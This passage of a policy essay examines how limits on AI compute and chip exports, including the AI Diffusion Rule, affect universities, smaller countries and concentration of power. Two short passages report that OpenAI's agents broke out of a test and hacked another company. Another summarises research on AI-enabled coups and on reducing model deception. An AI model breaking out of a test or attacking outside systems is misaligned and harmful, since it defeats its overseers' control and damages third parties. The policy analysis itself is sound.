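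The gap in everyday research was smaller. In 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a major AI conference, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Many academics adapted by studying models that companies had published. The number of NeurIPS papers on Google's 2018 language model BERT and closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

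All of this happened before any government limited the compute used for AI, except through export controls. The gap has probably widened since, because companies' share of the computing power in known AI supercomputers doubled between 2019 and 2025. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more computing power.

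### What a restriction would add

Public supercomputers give some small teams access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. The developers of the Turkish legal models used up to 400 H100s at MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. At 40% utilisation, 400 H100s could perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, twice what Google used to train PaLM in 2022. Colossus 2 could do the same work in under two and a half hours.

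Most existing rules would not affect a university with a cluster of that size, which would have to run for two years to reach even the European Union's threshold. Only a very low cap, such as the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute, would directly take the cluster away, and the university could still use its chips remotely at a monitored site.

A rule that adds almost no unevenness at first could add a lot as methods improve. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that as a capability gets cheaper to reproduce, more people find it worth acquiring, so the gap grows between those who want it and those the rules allow to have it. If a regulator lowered California's threshold by a factor of 2.8 a year to match the rate at which algorithms improve, the rule would cover a university with 400 H100s in about three years.

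Universities could also lose out even if they kept all their chips. Because they now do so much of their work on models that companies publish, a law that made companies stop publishing would hurt them more than most limits on hardware. Fei-Fei Li made this complaint about SB 1047, and it remains the best academic argument against holding developers liable for modified copies of their models.

### Do the "good guys" need supercomputers?

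Some recent safety research supports Yudkowsky's 2008 assumption that people working on safe AI could manage without supercomputers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) worked on small open models, which a university could easily run. They reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

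But AI agents at Anthropic ran these small experiments, and the company needs giant clusters to train and run such agents. A university that can rent them might be able to do similar work, but the rest will fall behind even in research on small models. It is also uncertain how well a fix for a known failure in a small model will work on a much more capable one.

Other safety projects need a mid-sized cluster. *Deep Ignorance*, which studied the effects of filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, used 128 H100s for about five days. On 16 chips, the same project would take about 40 days. It would also need approval under the draft treaty because it used more than 10^22 FLOP. Researchers could tolerate a five-week delay for one experiment, but they usually have to run many.

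Studying a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.AI's GLM-5.4, takes up 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three eight-chip servers can hold it. Researchers with those 24 chips could inspect the model's parameters and test its behaviour, although they could never have trained it. A cap of eight or 16 chips would make this difficult unless they compressed the model.

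Developers usually keep their most capable models private. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic justify building powerful models by arguing that nobody can properly understand the risks without access to the best ones. If they are right, outsiders need that access too. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. A small model would probably not have done this, so researchers could not have studied the behaviour on one.

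Yudkowsky's claim is therefore about half right. Many safety researchers can manage without owning a supercomputer, but they need to examine models that someone else has trained on one. A limit on large clusters harms them less than it might seem to, as long as they can study the models that the remaining clusters produce.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule divided the world

Countries without large clusters face a similar dependence. In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration tried to formalise it by publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. The table converts these limits into H100s, using AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

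| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| 18 favoured allies | None, for companies based in the group |
| Most other countries | 50,000 H100s each from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 after an agreement with Washington |
| Approved company from one of those other countries | 40,000 H100s in each country at first, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Small orders outside embargoed countries | 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, without a licence |
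| China, Russia and others under an arms embargo | Licences refused by default |

The favoured group included Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Its large cloud companies could apply for a general permission to build elsewhere, and what they built under it did not count against the host country's limit. They could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

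The limit on purchases without special permission, 50,000 H100s over three years, was generous for most countries. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, and few countries had plans for anything that large. But a month after the rule came out, Colossus alone already had 200,000 chips, four times the limit for Poland or India. The limit also didn't depend on population, so India was allowed one H100 for every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight.

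### Why the government wanted it

In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits from the same models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". BIS was arguing for both reduced and uneven distribution, with the largest clusters held in fewer places, and only in places the American government trusted.

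The United States also used chips as a bargaining tool. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes how the Emirati company G42, after months of talks, sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and became a partner of Microsoft in return for access to Nvidia chips. The administration wanted to replace such deals with a standard procedure. A company that accepted American security and human rights conditions could get far more chips than its country's ordinary limit allowed.

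The rule is hard to judge as a safety measure. Guards and secure software at a data centre reduce the risk of theft, whoever owns the chips. Removing Huawei equipment may reduce it too, but it also helps American companies compete with Huawei. Countries outside the favoured group had reason to suspect that the US government was using a real danger to win commercial advantages.

### Objections from partners and chip sellers

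The list of favoured countries was the easiest part to attack. Fortune (2025) noted that it left out Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, all close partners of the United States. The list excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members, although goods move freely among all of them. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

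A writer in The Diplomat (2025) objected more broadly that if AI becomes the main source of economic and military power, a rule that reserves the best models for a few allies will let a small group of countries dominate the rest. The 50,000-chip limit alone would not justify so strong an objection, but the rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced private models. No existing model was advanced enough to be covered, and models whose weights anyone could download were exempt.

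Nvidia complained of a "200+ page regulatory morass" and argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Oracle called it the most destructive rule ever to hit the American technology industry. Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also made the strategic argument that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to China. The Biden administration replied that China did not have enough advanced chips for itself, and that Huawei did not appear to have equipped a single data centre abroad with its own chips. In early 2025 the administration had the stronger case. But the companies' argument gets stronger as Huawei's production grows, so a rule meant to last for years could not rely on that reply for long.

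### The end of the rule, and what replaced it

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the administration's reasons were that the rule burdened industry, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with countries relegated to "second-tier" status. BIS never enforced the rule, but The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

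Nobody can say whether the AI Diffusion Rule's limits would have stopped smuggling or driven buyers to Huawei. The rule does show how quickly a list of favoured countries offends the others, since the diplomatic damage came before any order was refused. A later version might have offended fewer countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) suggested adding the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, giving India a higher limit, and telling every other country it could earn promotion.

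In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would instead have based export conditions on the size of the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, each equivalent to more than two H100s, would have received quick approval. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to negotiate with Washington. Size is a fairer criterion than nationality and more closely related to the danger, but the investment requirement had no obvious connection to safety. The department withdrew the draft in March.

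The rule on remote access that finally replaced the Diffusion Rule is narrower but stricter for some small buyers. Holland & Knight list the small-order exemption among the provisions it removed. This does not matter in most countries, because the worldwide licence requirement is gone too. But Thailand and Brazil are among five countries that now face a country-specific licence requirement. A Thai university that wants a few dozen advanced chips therefore seems to need a licence, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let it import 1,700 a year without one.

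European governments have also learnt that they can lose access to models as well as chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds, as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports. The European Commission began to assess the effect on European users and warned that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Anthropic has since released a newer Fable model, but a country that relies on foreign AI still depends on decisions in which it has no vote.

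### Who gains power from a restriction?

Howard, who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, thinks this kind of dependence could destroy society. Responding to a proposal to license the developers of the most advanced models, he argues that no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, because such models are general-purpose tools. A regulator who insists on safety must then keep the full model from the public and allow access only through a restricted service. The few people with full access can adapt the model to any purpose and use it to build better ones, so their advantage keeps growing.

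Restricting access to powerful models gives everyone who wants power a reason to obtain them. In 2023 Howard thought that a large company or a government could train its own model for about $100 million, and that others would resort to theft, bribery or blackmail. His list of the "haves" includes big companies, governments and organised crime. This is the "only outlaws" objection, with the same mixture of criminals and respectable institutions that Zimmermann described in 1991. Howard also believes that restriction would sacrifice protection, because most people would use powerful models to defend themselves and one another, and many independent experts would find threats that a handful of companies would miss.

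Some of his arguments have not held up. He argued that developing a model cannot do harm because harm only comes from using it, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. He thought society had time to wait, and cited an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Few people would defend that estimate after the progress of 2026. He also claimed that limits on training compute were impossible to enforce because gamers could pool their graphics chips over the internet. If that were true, the limits could not keep the public from getting advanced models, and he would have much less reason to worry about concentration.

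In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and that sufficiently capable AI could replace those people. They consider exclusive access to the best systems one of the main dangers. A licensing scheme that left one company or government office in control would make such a seizure easier, even if every licence holder obeyed the safety rules.

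But markets also concentrate power. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and no law gave it to them. Marciniak argues that such a company can practise "private governance", for example by deciding what research its customers may do or whose account to close. Marciniak considers size a problem only when people depend on a service they cannot easily replace, cannot see how the provider makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. A university that relies on free cloud credits can be in this position, and may drift towards research that suits the provider.

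The harm attributed to a restriction should therefore include only the concentration it adds. The invented example of 20 developers attributed the whole 5% chance of permanent entrenchment to the rule, which counted as a harm of 2.5. Suppose the market alone would have produced a 4% chance. The rule is then responsible for one percentage point, and the harm falls to 0.5. The rule now breaks even when each evader has an 8.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, up from 7.5%. These numbers are also invented, but the correction always favours the rule if the market is already concentrated.

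The design of the rule could matter more than this correction. An expensive licence protects the companies that already have one. A cap that applies to everyone limits the largest companies most, and could leave power less concentrated than the market would. Export controls neither protect nor limit domestic companies, but they increase one country's power over the others. Howard's objection is strong against expensive licences but much weaker against a universal cap, if the government enforcing the cap does not exempt itself.

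### Few machines, many users

The simplest remedy for small users is to exempt them. The Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* lists universities, medical institutions and research organisations among the buyers that the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption would have helped. But an exemption also helps evaders. Carnegie's analysts pointed out that a company could set up several shell organisations and order 1,700 H100s a year through each. Thirty shells could have matched a whole country's allocation. The analysts proposed reducing the exemption to about 300 chips, which would still cover most academic projects but not a university that wanted 400 at once. It might be better to base the exemption on who the buyer is, since a regulator can check that a university exists more easily than it can trace the owners of a new company.

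Exemptions do nothing for people who cannot afford the chips. The United States has a National AI Research Resource, and European governments pool supercomputers through a joint programme called EuroHPC. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats both as steps towards holding computing power in common. Such programmes could be cheap by the industry's standards. Giving 100 universities access to 400 H100s each would take 40,000 chips, or about $1.4 billion of hardware at Colossus's price per chip. This is 4% of what Colossus 2 had cost by August 2026, and the chips would equal about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

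Hardware alone would not close the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues note that large training runs need engineers who can divide work among many chips and repair failures, and few academic groups employ any. Because of low utilisation, the Turkish legal models were trained with about half the computing power that a well-run project might have had. Besiroglu and colleagues would also give priority to research that companies neglect, such as safety, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and models for neglected diseases. This would answer the concern that public compute only speeds up the race. But it would also give officials a say in what academics study, a milder version of the influence Marciniak fears from companies.

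Researchers studying the best models need access to those models more than they need chips. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend third-party audits and structured access, in which a company lets approved outsiders study a model under agreed conditions. Supervised access keeps the model's weights from spreading and would let a university examine a system it could never train. But the company decides what the researchers may see, and can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. A licence could remove that choice by making access for independent researchers a condition of running a very large cluster. The restriction would then give universities guaranteed access, which the market has not given them.

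Excluded countries need more than an invitation from an American company. One possibility is a shared international facility, where researchers from many countries use a few closely monitored machines. The BigScience project did part of this on a small scale when it produced openly licensed language models on publicly funded supercomputers. Because a few owners can serve many users, a shared facility could keep much of the benefit of limiting who holds supercomputers while making access less uneven.

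Whether a shared facility would work depends on who decides which experiments run. A chip running one team's experiment is not available to another, so members would have to agree on shares. Garrido-Merchán draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and rules the users could help change. The draft treaty's Executive Council fails the last condition because the United States and China would decide for everyone else. A facility that gave India or Brazil a real vote would meet it, but the chips would still be subject to American export law wherever they were installed, so the US government could refuse to let members replace them.
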